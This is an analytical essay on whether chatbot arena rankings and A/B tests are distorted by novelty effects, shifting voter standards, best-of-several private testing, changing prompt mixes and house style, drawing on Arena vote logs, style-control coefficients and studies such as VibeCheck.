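A/B tests measure how people use one version of a product over days or weeks, whereas an arena vote records a single choice between two unnamed answers. An effect on clicks that fades over time therefore does not by itself imply that an effect on votes will fade too. People might use a new chatbot more for two weeks and then return to their old habits without changing their minds about which answers are better, which would produce a novelty effect in their clicks but not in their votes. Someone could also grow tired of a chatbot's style but keep using it for work, in which case their votes might change while their usage stayed the same.

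Clicks may not reflect preference at all. When a bug made Bing's results very poor, the number of distinct queries per user rose by more than 10%, because people had to search again to find what they wanted. Users could have longer conversations with a chatbot that gives incomplete answers for the same reason.

Chatbot users also change what they ask. *When Both Sides Adapt* (Li, 2026) gives an invented example of two email-writing models. Both produce a usable draft for 90% of routine requests, but on difficult requests the new model succeeds 70% of the time and the old one 30%. The new model's routine drafts are often excellent, so most of its users try something difficult next, while most users of the old model make another routine request. Over two rounds, the old model succeeds about 87% of the time and the new one about 81%, even though the new model is at least as good at both kinds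 of task. In an A/B test, analysts could easily mistake the new model's falling success rate for a novelty effect.

Users can also be slow to discover an improvement. If they have learned that their chatbot is bad at difficult emails, they may not try one on its replacement for weeks, so the measured improvement would grow gradually, as it would with a primacy effect. Li adds that discarding the first days of a test can worsen the problem, because the two groups' questions are most similar then. Pairwise comparison avoids part of this problem by giving both models the same prompt. But if people gradually submit harder prompts to an arena, the results can still shift even if their tastes stay the same.

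Companies have published some A/B tests of AI products, but few details about how the effects changed over time. *LLM-Based Re-Ranking for Real Estate Search* (2026) does plot its results over time. From 7 April to 8 May 2026, half the users of a conversational property search saw listings that a language model had reordered, and the other half saw the original order. The reordered listings had a 5.3% higher click-through rate overall and stayed ahead throughout the test. This is evidence against a gain that vanished after a few days, though the gain could have shrunk. Because users were judging properties, the test provides little evidence about whether people tire of a chatbot's writing.

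*A Better Spur Should Start From Each Objective* (2026) compared two language models directly in a two-week test on a shopping service. A version of Qwen3-8B with extra training produced 3.14% more orders and 2.54% more conversation turns than DeepSeek-V3. These figures are averages over the two weeks, and a steady 3% gain would have the same average as a gain that fell evenly from 6% to zero, so the results can't rule out a novelty effect. The same difficulty applies to short tests of chatbot updates, such as OpenAI's A/B tests of GPT-4o. In August 2026, Sigerson and colleagues wrote only that a similar problem of predicting long-term effects "may exist for chatbots".

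The artefact that Kohavi and colleagues describe applies to arenas almost unchanged. A Bradley–Terry rating calculated from all of a model's votes so far is a kind of running average, and it is least reliable in the first days. If people pay most attention to models that enter near the top, they will tend to see those models slip afterwards, even if voters' preferences don't change. Comparing votes from separate weeks would be a better way to test whether preferences have changed than looking at a graph of the published rating.

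A researcher could adapt Google's exposure groups to votes by randomly assigning people to one of two chatbot styles for a month, then having everyone judge the same pairs of answers with the chatbots' names hidden. The two chatbots would have to be equally helpful, or people would learn which style came from the better chatbot, as Google's users learned which ads were worth clicking.

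## Blind arena votes on unchanged models over time

Public arenas cannot assign people to spend a month with one chatbot's style, but Arena has shown voters unchanged versions of some models for months at a time. Chen and colleagues used its public vote log to examine whether people's verdicts on an unchanged model shift over time.

### Harsher verdicts on the same models

The log covers 129 models. Chen and colleagues kept the 106 that were frozen: 33 that developers offer as dated snapshots, such as gpt-4-0613, and 73 whose developers have published fixed weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). They left out the other 23 because the model behind each name could change from one month to the next. The frozen models formed 2,231 pairs, which received 1,260,967 votes between May 2023 and August 2024.

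Simply counting "both are bad" votes each month would hide any change in standards, because Arena kept adding better models. Voters rejected both answers in 19.4% of all votes in May 2023 and 20.6% in August 2024, although the answers had improved a great deal in between. Chen and colleagues therefore gave each pair its own baseline:

y = α(pair) + β·t + error

Here y is 1 if the vote is "both are bad" and 0 otherwise, and t is the number of months since 1 May 2023. The baseline α(pair), a pair fixed effect, accounts for how good the two models are, so the slope β depends only on how verdicts on the same two models change over time. The same regression works for other outcomes.

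| Outcome | Average | Change per month, May 2023 to August 2024 | Change per month, January to August 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Both are bad" | 17.1% | +1.71 (0.18) | +1.91 (0.23) |
| One answer wins | 63.9% | −1.62 (0.14) | −1.96 (0.16) |
| Tie | 19.0% | −0.09 (0.22) | +0.05 (0.29) |
| Stronger model wins, among votes for a winner | 66.7% | +0.13 (0.13) | 0.00 (0.13) |

The changes are in percentage points, with standard errors in brackets. The stronger model is the one with the higher Bradley–Terry rating over the whole period. The last row covers only pairs at least 20 points apart.

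Voters became much more likely to reject both answers. The extra rejections replaced votes for a winner, while ties held steady. But when voters chose a winner in 2024, they chose the stronger model as often in August as in January.

A simpler check gives a similar result. Fourteen pairs of frozen models each received at least 50 votes in both May to October 2023 and February to August 2024. The share of "both are bad" votes rose for all fourteen pairs, from an average of 15.5% to 23.3%. The later votes came about five months after the earlier ones, so the share rose by roughly 1.5 percentage points a month.

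### Changes in the models, prompts or site

Voters may see a frozen model behave differently over time because its operator may change its hidden instructions or the limit on answer length. Chen and colleagues looked for signs of such changes in answer length, which was stable for only 8 of 40 models. Llama 3 70B's answers grew by 5.9% a month, while Claude 3 Opus's shrank by 3.2%. Among pairs of length-stable models, rejections still clearly rose, but more slowly, by 1.16 points a month.

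Voters might also have started asking harder questions. The log contains no prompt text, but it includes labels for each prompt's language, whether it involves code or mathematics, and seven kinds of difficulty. Adjusting for all of these reduced the rise only slightly, to 1.63 points a month. On easy English prompts, the rise was 1.30 points a month. Prompts that recur often come closest to repeating the same question, but their estimate of 1.61 had a standard error of 0.96, which is too imprecise to show whether harder questions explain the rise.

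The site's programmers changed the voting page 56 times during the period. The share of rejections rose by 1.03 points a month even between those changes. At the eleven largest changes, the share moved up or down by an average of 1.6 points, the same as on dates that Chen and colleagues picked for comparison.

Given these checks, at least part of the rise probably comes from the voters. The size of the rise is less certain, since estimates range from about 1 to 2.6 points a month.

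### Regular voters and newcomers

Verdicts would become harsher if more sceptical voters replaced early enthusiasts, even if no one changed their mind. The log identifies voters by a code based on their network address, so one code may cover a whole office. Among the 24,508 codes that appear over at least a month, rejections rose by 1.90 points a month within the same code. When Chen and colleagues compared the same code's votes on the same pair, more than a month apart, the rise was 2.30 points, with a standard error of 0.68.

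Newcomers also became harsher. Their first recorded vote on the same pair was 1.25 points more likely to be "both are bad" for each month later they arrived. They could hardly have learned higher standards from voting on Arena, so they probably developed them by using chatbots elsewhere.

Seeing a strong answer did not make voters more likely to choose "both are bad" in their next comparison. Arena draws the models for each comparison, so the strength of the models a voter saw last time is largely random. When the better model in the previous comparison was 100 points stronger, the chance of a "both are bad" vote changed by −0.11 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.09. The change was −0.25 percentage points when each voter was compared only with themselves. The slow rise therefore fits adaptation-level theory, in which a person's standard follows the average of everything they have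 encountered, better than it fits a brief contrast with the previous comparison.

That test measured the strength of the previous models, not their style. Researchers could use the same log to study habituation over very short periods by checking whether people are more or less likely to choose a model when they have just read an answer from it. But one answer is very little exposure, so using a model every day could still affect people's choices even if this check found no effect.

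The rise in rejections could be a kind of novelty effect. ChatGPT was about five months old when the data begin, and people may have forgiven bad answers because getting any answer from a computer was exciting. As the excitement wore off, they would have judged all chatbots more harshly, even on their first visit to Arena. Chen and colleagues favour rising standards, but they have no record of what voters used elsewhere. They also cannot separate higher standards from closer reading, or the effect of better models from that of anything else that grew steadily over the same months. Whatever the explanation, the change applied to chatbots in general and did not favour new ones over old ones.

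### Correcting for the voters' standards

Because so many models shared the change, Chen and colleagues could estimate it from some models and remove it from others. For each of 18 frozen models with many votes, they used the frozen pairs that didn't include that model to estimate how much harsher voters were in each month. They then subtracted those monthly effects from the verdicts on that model.

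Suppose that between March and June, rejections rise from 14% to 19% on one model's pairs and by 4 points on the other pairs. The correction leaves a rise of 1 point that might be related to the model. Without the correction, a developer could conclude that the model had become substantially worse.

Before the correction, 17 of the 18 models had a significant rise, and the average change was 1.40 points a month. After the correction, the average change was 0.19 points a month, with three models still having a significant rise and one a significant fall.

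This correction would not remove a novelty effect specific to one model, because the other models' pairs would not share it. A new model whose rejections rose faster than every other model's would therefore be worth investigating. But a change in how the company ran the model could also cause the rise, and the correction would not separate the two causes.

### Room for a launch advantage

The main concern for rankings is that new models may win extra votes that they later lose. If they do, the vote shares within a pair should show a trend as the newer model ages. The stronger model's share stayed flat in 2024, which is some evidence against such a fading advantage.

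The evidence is indirect because the stronger model is not always the newer one. When a small new model meets a large old one, a fading novelty effect would raise the stronger model's share. If the newer model is the stronger one in a fraction f of the votes, and its share of wins drops by d points, the stronger model's share drops by

f·d − (1 − f)·d = (2f − 1)·d

At f = 0.8, 60% of the fading would show up. At f = 0.5, none of it would.

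The 95% margin on the 2024 trend is about ±0.26 points a month. Suppose new models lose 2 points of their win share over their first two months, and f is 0.8. If every vote involved such a model, the stronger model's share would fall by 0.6 points a month, which the study should have detected. If only a fifth of the votes involved one, the share would fall by about 0.12 points a month, well within the margin. Gains by some models and similar losses by others could also cancel out in the average.

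The results for 2023 are less reassuring, because the stronger model's share dropped in the first months, at one point to 9.4 points below its May 2023 level, and from December stayed between 4.1 and 6.0 points below that level. The drop could have happened because a launch advantage wore off, if the stronger models were mostly new, or because people voted less carefully. Only about 59,000 of the 646,000 votes in this part of the analysis date from 2023, and they involve a small set of early models, so the drop is weak evidence for any explanation.

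The data also end in August 2024, and voters have had more than two years since then to grow bored with chatbot prose.

### Following new models from their release

A more direct test would track the newer model's share of wins in each week after its release, always against the same frozen rival. The rival would need to have been available for at least several months, so that its own newness had mostly worn off. The researcher would count only blind votes that picked a winner, give each pair of models its own baseline, and average the pairs by weeks since release. The newer model's share would start high and fall to a steady level if there were a novelty effect, or start low and rise if voters needed time to get used to an unfamiliar style.

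Votes on pairs of old models from the same weeks would serve as a control. If the more recent of two old models also loses ground, the likely cause is something general, such as a change in the prompts. A release can also attract different voters. Rejections on pairs of unchanged models rose by about 5 points when GPT-4o arrived in May 2024, although they fell by 1.3 points when a new version of GPT-4 Turbo arrived a month earlier. The researcher should check whether the result also holds among people who were already voting before the release.

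To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in win rate from 52% to 50%, the test needs about 9,800 votes that pick a winner from the early period and as many from the later one. Few pairs of models have that many, but the public log is large enough to combine hundreds of pairs.

Nobody appears to have published this test. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) came close in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, which used the same log to test whether ratings correctly predict votes between closely related models. For example, Llama 3 70B beat Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of their 7,797 decisive votes, whereas their results against other models implied 60.3%. Votes between two versions of the same model were as one-sided as if the rating gap were 1.37 times as large. The likely reason is that similar answers differ in only a few details, so the better one stands out.

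Launches could have distorted this result, because Arena shows new models frequently and often pairs them with their predecessors. Bakshi and colleagues therefore recalculated it with a separate score for each model each week and got 1.36. When they instead discarded every model's first four weeks, they got 1.64. Neither check shows whether new models' scores fall after launch, though the weekly scores are most of what an analyst would need to find out.

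Their main finding also affects which rival to compare a new model with. A new version will tend to beat its predecessor by more than the two models' ratings imply, even without a novelty effect. To detect a novelty effect, researchers therefore need to check whether the early lead shrinks, rather than how large it is.

### Stronger rivals and recalculated ratings

Without the direct test, people tend to look at graphs of published ratings. If a model's rating falls after launch, it may seem to some that the model was overrated at first, while others take the fall as proof that it got worse. A programmer who goes by mayerwin built a public dashboard, *Arena AI Model ELO History*, with one line per developer that tracks the developer's highest-rated flagship model. On its page, mayerwin promised to expose "hidden nerfing", meaning that companies quietly weaken models after release, and treated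 any downward trend between releases as degradation.

When mayerwin presented the dashboard on the programmers' forum Hacker News in *Arena AI Model ELO History*, several readers objected that old models lose points simply because better ones arrive. Another reader disagreed, noting that the other models' scores did not drop when Gemini 2.5 Pro appeared in June 2025. Who is right depends on how the ranking fixes its scale.

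Bradley–Terry determines only the gaps between models' scores, so whoever runs the ranking has to choose a reference point for the scale. Suppose three models score 1,100, 1,000 and 900, and the ranking always sets the average to 1,000. Then a new model is added that is 200 points better than the best of them. On the old scale it would score 1,300 and raise the average to 1,075, so the ranking subtracts 75 points from every score. All three old models appear to decline, although the gaps between them have not changed. If the ranking instead holds one old model at a fixed score, adding a new model does not by itself lower the old models' scores.

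In at least one of Arena's own rankings, a rising average could pull a model's score down. According to Releasebot's *Arena AI Release Notes*, Arena changed the scoring in November 2026 for its Agent Arena, which ranks models on longer tasks. It now ties scores to a set of established models to prevent this.

Other models' scores can still change when one model's score is held fixed, because each recalculation includes new votes against new opponents. Bradley–Terry assumes that one score predicts a model's results against every opponent, which is only roughly true. A model that easily beats weak opponents but does worse than its score predicts against strong ones will lose points as more strong models join.

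Early matchups between a new version and its predecessor could have a similar effect. If the new version is 40 points better, the multiplier of 1.37 makes its lead in those matchups look like about 55. Its rating could start too high and fall as votes from matchups with unrelated models accumulate, which would look just like a fading novelty effect.

Changes to the calculation can also shift a model's score on a graph. In July 2025, Arena began giving less weight to comparisons involving models that appear very often, to offset the uneven number of votes per model. A score may change across that date for this reason alone.

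### The luckiest of several versions

Developers can test several versions of a future model on Arena under code names and publish only the one that does best. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) counted 27 private versions from Meta shortly before it released Llama 4, and 10 from Google between January and March 2025. Most of these researchers worked at Cohere, which also enters models in the ranking.

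A version's score after a few thousand votes is partly luck, and the highest of many scores probably had good luck. As an illustration, take 50 identical versions with 3,000 votes each, against opponents of about the same strength whose ratings are well established. The random error in each rating has a standard deviation of about

174 × 2 × √(1 − t) / √n

Against evenly matched opponents, the standard error of a model's score is about 347√((1 − t)/n) Elo points, where n is the number of votes and t is the share of ties and "both are bad" votes, each of which counts as half a win. With n = 3,000 and t = 0.36, this is about 5 points. The highest of 50 random draws averages about 2.25 standard deviations above the mean, so the luckiest of 50 versions would score about 11 points too high.

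That agrees with the estimate in Arena's reply of a gain of around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. Singh and colleagues had simulated a much larger gain, but their paper reports its size inconsistently, as about 100 points for 10 versions in one place and about 50 points for 20 versions in another. In *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note accompanying the reply, Arena objected that the simulated gain depended entirely on how widely the researchers had let the versions' scores vary.

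Part of the disagreement is about what counts as bias. If some versions are truly better, choosing the best one brings a lasting gain, and only the part due to luck fades. Arena regards helping developers find the best version as part of a ranking's purpose. When Singh and colleagues secretly entered two identical copies of one model, the copies scored 1,052 and 1,069. Arena correctly replied that this gap was within the margin of error, but that also means a developer free to publish only the higher score would have gained 17 points by luck.

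The luck fades because votes after the release are a fresh sample. If the published rating combines old and new votes, a bonus of 11 points falls to 5.5 after 3,000 fresh votes and to 1.1 after 27,000. The model would seem to lose appeal over its first weeks, even if no voter's taste changed. Since September 2025, Arena has labeled the score of a model it tested anonymously "preliminary" until the model gets enough votes after its public release. The direct test could avoid the problem by excluding all votes from before the release.

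### A changing mix of prompts

A model's rating also depends on what people ask. Singh and colleagues found that prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9% of Arena's total in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. If a model won 60% of votes against a rival on English prompts and 45% on the rest, this shift would reduce its overall share from 56.4% to 53.5%, and its lead from about 45 Elo points to about 24. Comparing it with a fixed rival would not prevent this, because both models receive the new mix of prompts.

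The mix can also change quickly. Chinese prompts made up 5% to 7% of the total in 2023 and 16.4% in March 2024, around the time Arena introduced a Chinese ranking, but only 6.2% in January 2025. A model released during such a surge could rise or fall in the following months depending on how good its Chinese was.

Arena sometimes changes the mix of votes behind its scores. In May 2026 it started counting votes from one-model chats that it had turned into comparisons. These chats contain more long queries, hard prompts and coding, and the company warned that scores might shift slightly as it added votes from previous months. The same month, it revised the score of the image model gpt-image-2 to reflect its full user base, which suggests that the first score came from a narrower group of voters.

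Analysts can adjust for the mix by comparing votes within each language or type of task, provided that the labels stay consistent, which they don't always. Instruction-following prompts appear to become much rarer in *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*, which Arena published as LMArena in July 2025, but the company traced most of the drop to a new, stricter model for labelling prompts. Repeated prompts would be a better control. Singh and colleagues found that 7.3% of one month's prompts appeared again word for word the next month, so a researcher with access to the text could compare early and late votes on identical questions.

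### Anchoring scores on an old model

The July 2025 analysis also includes graphs of models' scores over time on a fixed scale. LMArena held mixtral-8x7b-instruct-v0.1, an open model added in December 2023, at 1,114 points in every calculation, so a model's score falls only if its estimated lead over Mixtral shrinks. In the discussion of mayerwin's dashboard, one reader recalled that Arena's ranking used the same anchor. If it still did, the arrival of a better model would not by itself have lowered the scores on the dashboard.

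Anchoring scores to Mixtral is only a partial remedy, because voters' opinion of Mixtral can change while its score stays fixed. Most other models will gain points without improving if voters tire of Mixtral's style, or if they ask for more code and Mixtral is bad at coding. LMArena attributes some of the movement in scores to causes other than taste, including a redesign that let people keep voting within one conversation.

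Anchors also become less useful as they age. Singh and colleagues found that Arena had almost stopped showing 205 of its 243 public models. When an anchor is rarely shown, new models connect to it only through chains of other comparisons, some of them made when people asked different things. In a simulation with four models and a changing mix of tasks, removing one model halfway through reordered the ranking.

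Using several old models as anchors would reduce the dependence on any one of them and make a decline over time easier to interpret. If a new model's lead over two old, unrelated models shrinks while the gap between those two stays the same, a shift of the whole scale cannot be the cause. Novelty would then be a plausible explanation, as long as the analyst used only votes cast after the new model's release and compared similar prompts.

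## House style in arena votes

Tracking votes over time can show that preferences changed, but not what voters liked about the answers. Voters may have liked the house style, meaning the length, formatting, tone and phrasing that recur in one developer's models or in chatbots generally. Arena has estimated how strongly several of these features correlate with winning votes, and it adjusts its ratings for some of them.

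### Adding style to the ratings

LMSYS's *Does style matter?*, a blog post from August 2024, opened with two puzzles: why GPT-4o mini, a small model, ranked so high, and why Claude ranked so low. To investigate, LMSYS introduced style control, which adds the style differences between two answers to the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(A beats B) = σ(s(A) − s(B) + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄)

As before, s is a model's score and σ turns a difference into a probability. The four z terms are the differences in length, lists, headers and bold text. The fit estimates the coefficients γ together with the scores. Because every model has its own score, the estimate of γ comes mainly from differences between votes on the same models. If a model wins more often when its answer is long, the coefficient for length goes up.

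LMSYS measures length in tokens, the word fragments that language models process. For each feature f it calculates

(f(A) − f(B)) / (f(A) + f(B))

and then puts the results for all four features on a common scale, in standard deviations. Dividing by the sum makes the difference proportional. Answers of 500 and 520 tokens differ by 20/1,020, or about 0.02, while answers of 20 and 40 tokens differ by 20/60, or about 0.33. AlpacaEval, an automated benchmark with its own length adjustment, uses the raw difference, so it would treat the two pairs alike.

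LMSYS fitted the model three times, with these coefficients:

| Features in the fit | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length and formatting | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

A coefficient of 0.249 means an answer one standard deviation longer than its rival, from an equally strong model, wins about 56% of the time. That is an advantage of about 43 Elo points (0.249 × 174). The same difference in lists adds only about 5 points. When LMSYS left length out, the coefficient for lists more than tripled, presumably because answers with more lists tend to be longer.

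### The August 2024 ranking

Style control rearranged much of the ranking below first place. Models could share a rank.

| Model | Original rank | Controlling for length | Controlling for formatting | Controlling for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Grok 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 5 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
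| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok 2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

GPT-4o mini and Grok 2 mini had tied with Claude 3.5 Sonnet for sixth place, but both dropped well below it when LMSYS controlled for length and formatting. On prompts that LMSYS classed as hard, the same adjustment moved Claude 3.5 Sonnet from second to a tie for first and Claude 3 Opus from fourteenth to seventh, while GPT-4o mini fell from fourth to eleventh. Length and formatting therefore seem to explain much of why the mini models had ranked so high and the Claude models so low.

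Adjusting for formatting alone moved Claude 3 Opus up eight places, although the coefficients for formatting are small. A small coefficient can still change the rank of a model that uses much less formatting than other models, especially where many models have similar scores.

### Tone and emojis

In April 2025, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* extended the method to emojis and tone. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash sorted the answers into five tones, from very negative ("strongly dismissive", sarcastic) to very positive (enthusiastic, "very cheerful"). LMArena then estimated coefficients with and without the earlier style features.

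| Feature | With length and formatting | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Very positive tone | 0.029 | 0.042 |
| Positive tone | 0.015 | 0.026 |
| Neutral tone | −0.026 | −0.046 |
| Negative tone | −0.043 | −0.052 |
| Very negative tone | −0.003 | 0.001 |
| Number of emojis | −0.004 | −0.005 |

Length was still far more important, with a coefficient of 0.238. The number of emojis made almost no difference once the fit included tone. Grok 3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell in the ranking, while Claude 3.7, which has a more subdued style, rose.

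Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. These are raw win rates, so they also reflect differences in length and in the strength of the models. Very negative answers beat negative ones 65% of the time. Arena attributes this to requests such as "Roast me", where a model that plays along does better than one that avoids the request.

A simple familiarity bias does not easily explain why cheerful answers beat neutral ones. LMArena ran the study because recent models seemed more emotionally expressive than their predecessors. If so, experienced voters had probably read more of the older, flatter style, and familiarity should have favored neutral answers. The preference for cheerful answers could reflect a novelty effect or simply a liking for warmth.

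### Estimates from October 2026

Arena has shown its ranking with style control by default since May 2025, according to Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) in *RSI Arena*. They used the same four features to rate chatbots built by ten AI agents. Each agent ran on a different leading model, and all of them started from the same base model. People at a conference and online compared these chatbots, and one that NVIDIA had made from that base model, in blind votes. Each agent then received the votes on its own chatbot and had three more days to improve it before a second round of voting.

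| Votes (95% interval in brackets) | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First round | 0.169 (−0.036 to 0.370) | 0.294 (0.118 to 0.485) | −0.007 (−0.190 to 0.174) | 0.223 (0.030 to 0.445) |
| Second round | 0.394 (0.242 to 0.559) | 0.222 (0.065 to 0.366) | 0.117 (−0.016 to 0.252) | −0.007 (−0.162 to 0.164) |
| Arena, 2024 | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |

Arena's figure for length falls within both intervals, while its figure for lists falls below both. The gap for lists is weak evidence that voters have come to like lists more since 2024, because the voters were different people, the chatbots were much weaker than the leading models of 2026, and the two rounds produced only 795 and 1,096 usable votes. The units also differ, since each study expresses its coefficients in standard deviations of its own data. Some chatbots in the two rounds wrote very short answers, so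 one standard deviation of length was probably a bigger difference than on Arena.

The longer answer won 72% of the first round's decisive votes. Its share ranged from 57% when it was less than 1.2 times as long as the other to 81% when it was more than 6.7 times as long.

One agent concluded from its votes that length was "the only lever" and changed its chatbot's instructions and training answers to encourage longer responses. Another used a reward model to choose between versions of its chatbot. By the agent's own measurement, the reward model agreed with the votes about as well as answer length did. Reward models can also learn a preference for formatting, so a bias in a few hundred votes can quickly change how a chatbot writes.

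### Style as part of quality

One objection to style control is that it discounts features that make answers more useful. Headings help people find what they need, and a longer answer may be more complete. In the second round of *RSI Arena*, NVIDIA's chatbot led the one trained by GPT-6 Astra by 93 points before style control. It won 39 of their direct comparisons and lost 18, including some with web search. With style control the two were nearly level, at 1,054 and 1,061 points. Someone choosing between them might reasonably give more weight to the direct comparisons than to the style-controlled scores.

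The usual reply is that the two ratings answer different questions. The ordinary rating predicts which answer people will choose, while the adjusted one estimates which they would choose if both had the same length and formatting. The adjusted rating is useful because style is cheap to change. A user can ask for bullet points or a shorter answer, but can't make a model know more by asking. LMSYS presented style control as a way to see both effects separately, and I think that is the best case for it.<br>

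The reply works only if the regression separates style from substance, and LMSYS acknowledged that it may not. When a model explains its reasoning step by step, for example, its answer becomes both longer and better. The coefficient for length then includes some of the benefit of the reasoning. If half of the 43-point effect came from useful content, style control would deduct about 21 points too many from a model whose answers are typically one standard deviation longer than its rivals'.

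Style control can also remove only part of the effect of length. The median answer from the chatbot trained by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash grew from 61 tokens to 508, and the chatbot's deficit to NVIDIA's shrank from 207 points to 35 even with style control. The new answers may have contained more of what people wanted, or the adjustment may have been too small for such an extreme change. Length can't have been the only factor in the experiment, since another chatbot gained 98 points while its answers stayed about the same length.

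LMSYS planned randomised trials to settle such questions. Researchers could take one answer, lay it out with and without headings and lists, and randomly choose which version each voter sees. Any difference in votes would then come from the layout. Such a trial would measure the layout's full effect, including any help it gives the reader, but would not show whether voters liked the layout because they were used to it.

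### Two popular Llama models

A similar puzzle arose with Meta's Llama 3 70B before LMSYS introduced style control. When it came out in April 2024, Arena voters liked it about as much as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, although those two models did better on traditional benchmarks. In *VibeCheck*, Dunlap, Mandal and colleagues (2024) looked for an explanation in the votes.

The researchers had GPT-4o read small batches of answer pairs and propose traits that differed between the two models, such as "formal" versus "friendly". Two other language models then judged which answer in each pair had more of each trait. The researchers discarded traits on which these judges disagreed or which did not separate the models. They used the remaining traits to predict which model had written an answer and which answer the voter had preferred.

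Llama used more formatting, examples and humour than its rivals, and talked less about ethics and its own limitations. It also used "I", "we" and "you" about three times as often. Voters tended to prefer humour, formatting and less commentary on ethics, which may explain part of Llama's popularity. However, humour and emotional expression were associated with winning on writing prompts but losing on science and coding prompts.

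The traits predicted the preferred answer only 61% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. A standard list of traits that GPT-4o wrote without seeing the answers did about as well. Other factors, perhaps including accuracy, must therefore have decided much of the voting. Dunlap and colleagues also warn that an accurate answer may seem more engaging because it is clear, so the apparent effect of engagement may really be an effect of quality.

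A year later, Meta used the arena to promote a model with a style tuned for conversation. Meta's launch post of 5 April, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), advertised a score of 1417 for an "experimental chat version" of Llama 4 Maverick, which was different from the version people could download. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced on 8 April, Arena said that Meta "should have made it clearer" that the experimental version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Arena released more than 2,000 of its comparisons and promised to add the downloadable version and update its policies.

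In the released comparisons, an experimental Meta model consistently wrote longer, more heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). The downloadable version entered the ranking in 32nd place, according to a user's post quoted in Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*. Meta said that it experiments with many versions and that the experimental model was optimised for chat. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* pointed out that Arena had not specifically forbidden customised versions.

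Arena's policy is now stricter. Under the April 2026 version of its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, a developer that wants a model listed before its public release must confirm in writing that the tested and released versions are identical. If they turn out to differ, Arena removes the model until it can retest it. Arena probably added this rule after the summer of 2025, because LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy*, which includes changes from that June and July, does not contain it.

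The gap between the two versions of Maverick suggests that tuning for conversation can win a lot of votes, but it does not show why. Voters may have found the experimental version fresh, liked its warmth and detail, or received better answers from it.

### Recognising a model by its style

Familiarity can favour one developer over another only if their models write differently. *VibeCheck* used traits such as jokes and bold text to identify whether Llama 3 or one of its rivals had written an answer, with 80% accuracy. A reader could notice these traits, unlike the word patterns that a trained classifier can exploit.

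How recognisable a model is depends on the task and the model it is compared with. Dunlap and colleagues compared GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B on mathematics problems that both had solved correctly. The traits identified which model wrote an answer 97% of the time, partly because Llama explained each step at length under a separate heading. Accuracy was 71% for news summaries by two older models and 99% for image captions by GPT-4V and Gemini 1.5 Flash, because GPT-4V tended to turn a picture into a story. On arena prompts, answers were harder to tell apart in science and coding than in creative writing and general chat.

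Language models did the judging in these tests, so the figures don't show how often a person would recognise which model wrote a response. Dunlap and colleagues say that people can often do so after using a set of models for a long time, but they did not test this. Arena could test it by asking voters to guess the models before it reveals the names. If regular users of a model recognised it more often than other people did, researchers could check whether those users still favoured it when they failed to recognise it. If they did, that would suggest they liked the style itself, rather than the developer's reputation.

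### Separating familiarity from taste

A positive coefficient for lists could reflect familiarity, usefulness or a tendency of models to use lists in their better answers. To isolate familiarity, the rating model needs a measure of each voter's experience:

P(A beats B) = σ(s(A) − s(B) + (γ + δe)z)

Here z is the style difference and e is the voter's previous exposure to that style, relative to the average voter's. The coefficient γ is the preference of a voter with average exposure, and δ is the change in that preference as exposure increases. A positive δ suggests familiarity bias, while a negative δ suggests that voters tire of the style and favor something new.

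For example, if γ is 0.20 and δ is 0.05, a voter with little exposure (e = −1) has a coefficient of 0.15, equivalent to 26 Elo points, and a voter with a lot of exposure (e = 1) has a coefficient of 0.25, equivalent to 43 points. Without data on exposure, the fit would give about 0.20 for everyone, much as it would if exposure made no difference.

Another possible test is to compare users of different assistants. If regular users of a chatbot that writes long answers have a higher coefficient for length than users of a terse one, familiarity could be the reason. But people may have chosen their chatbot because they already liked its style. A change in the coefficient after the same person switched chatbots would be stronger evidence. Scale AI's Showdown compares the model a person is using with another, so it at least identifies the incumbent model, unlike an ordinary arena vote.

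Arena's published coefficients meet neither test. In July 2025, LMArena described them as fairly stable over time. The length coefficient barely changed, from 0.249 in August 2024 to 0.238 in April 2025, though the later fit included tone. This is some evidence against a rapid shift in voters' overall taste for long answers, but it doesn't rule out familiarity bias, because opposite changes among different voters could cancel out.

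The coefficients can also change while voters' preferences stay the same. If voters' preference for length is fixed at 0.7 per unit of the proportional difference, the reported coefficient is about 0.25 when that difference has a standard deviation of 0.35. If chatbots' answers become more similar in length and the standard deviation falls to 0.25, the coefficient drops to about 0.18.

Chatbots are quite likely to converge in style, since Arena shares conversation data with developers, and Singh and colleagues argue that developers with more models and more votes can adapt to what wins votes there. If every chatbot adopted the same house style, a regression on arena votes could not detect a preference for it, because both answers in every comparison would have that style.

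Conversations with several votes give a little information about the effect of recent exposure. After each vote, two new models continue the conversation, and both receive the winning answer as context. LMArena found that Gemini models did worse in later rounds than in the first, but the decline was smaller when the previous winning answer also came from a Gemini model. Results for OpenAI's models were mixed. The smaller decline could be due to familiarity, or to Gemini models continuing more smoothly from each other's answers. Voters who had just chosen a Gemini answer may also have already liked that style. Either of the first two explanations could also apply to the same-developer advantage in Arena's converted chats, which Arena has corrected for since May 2026.

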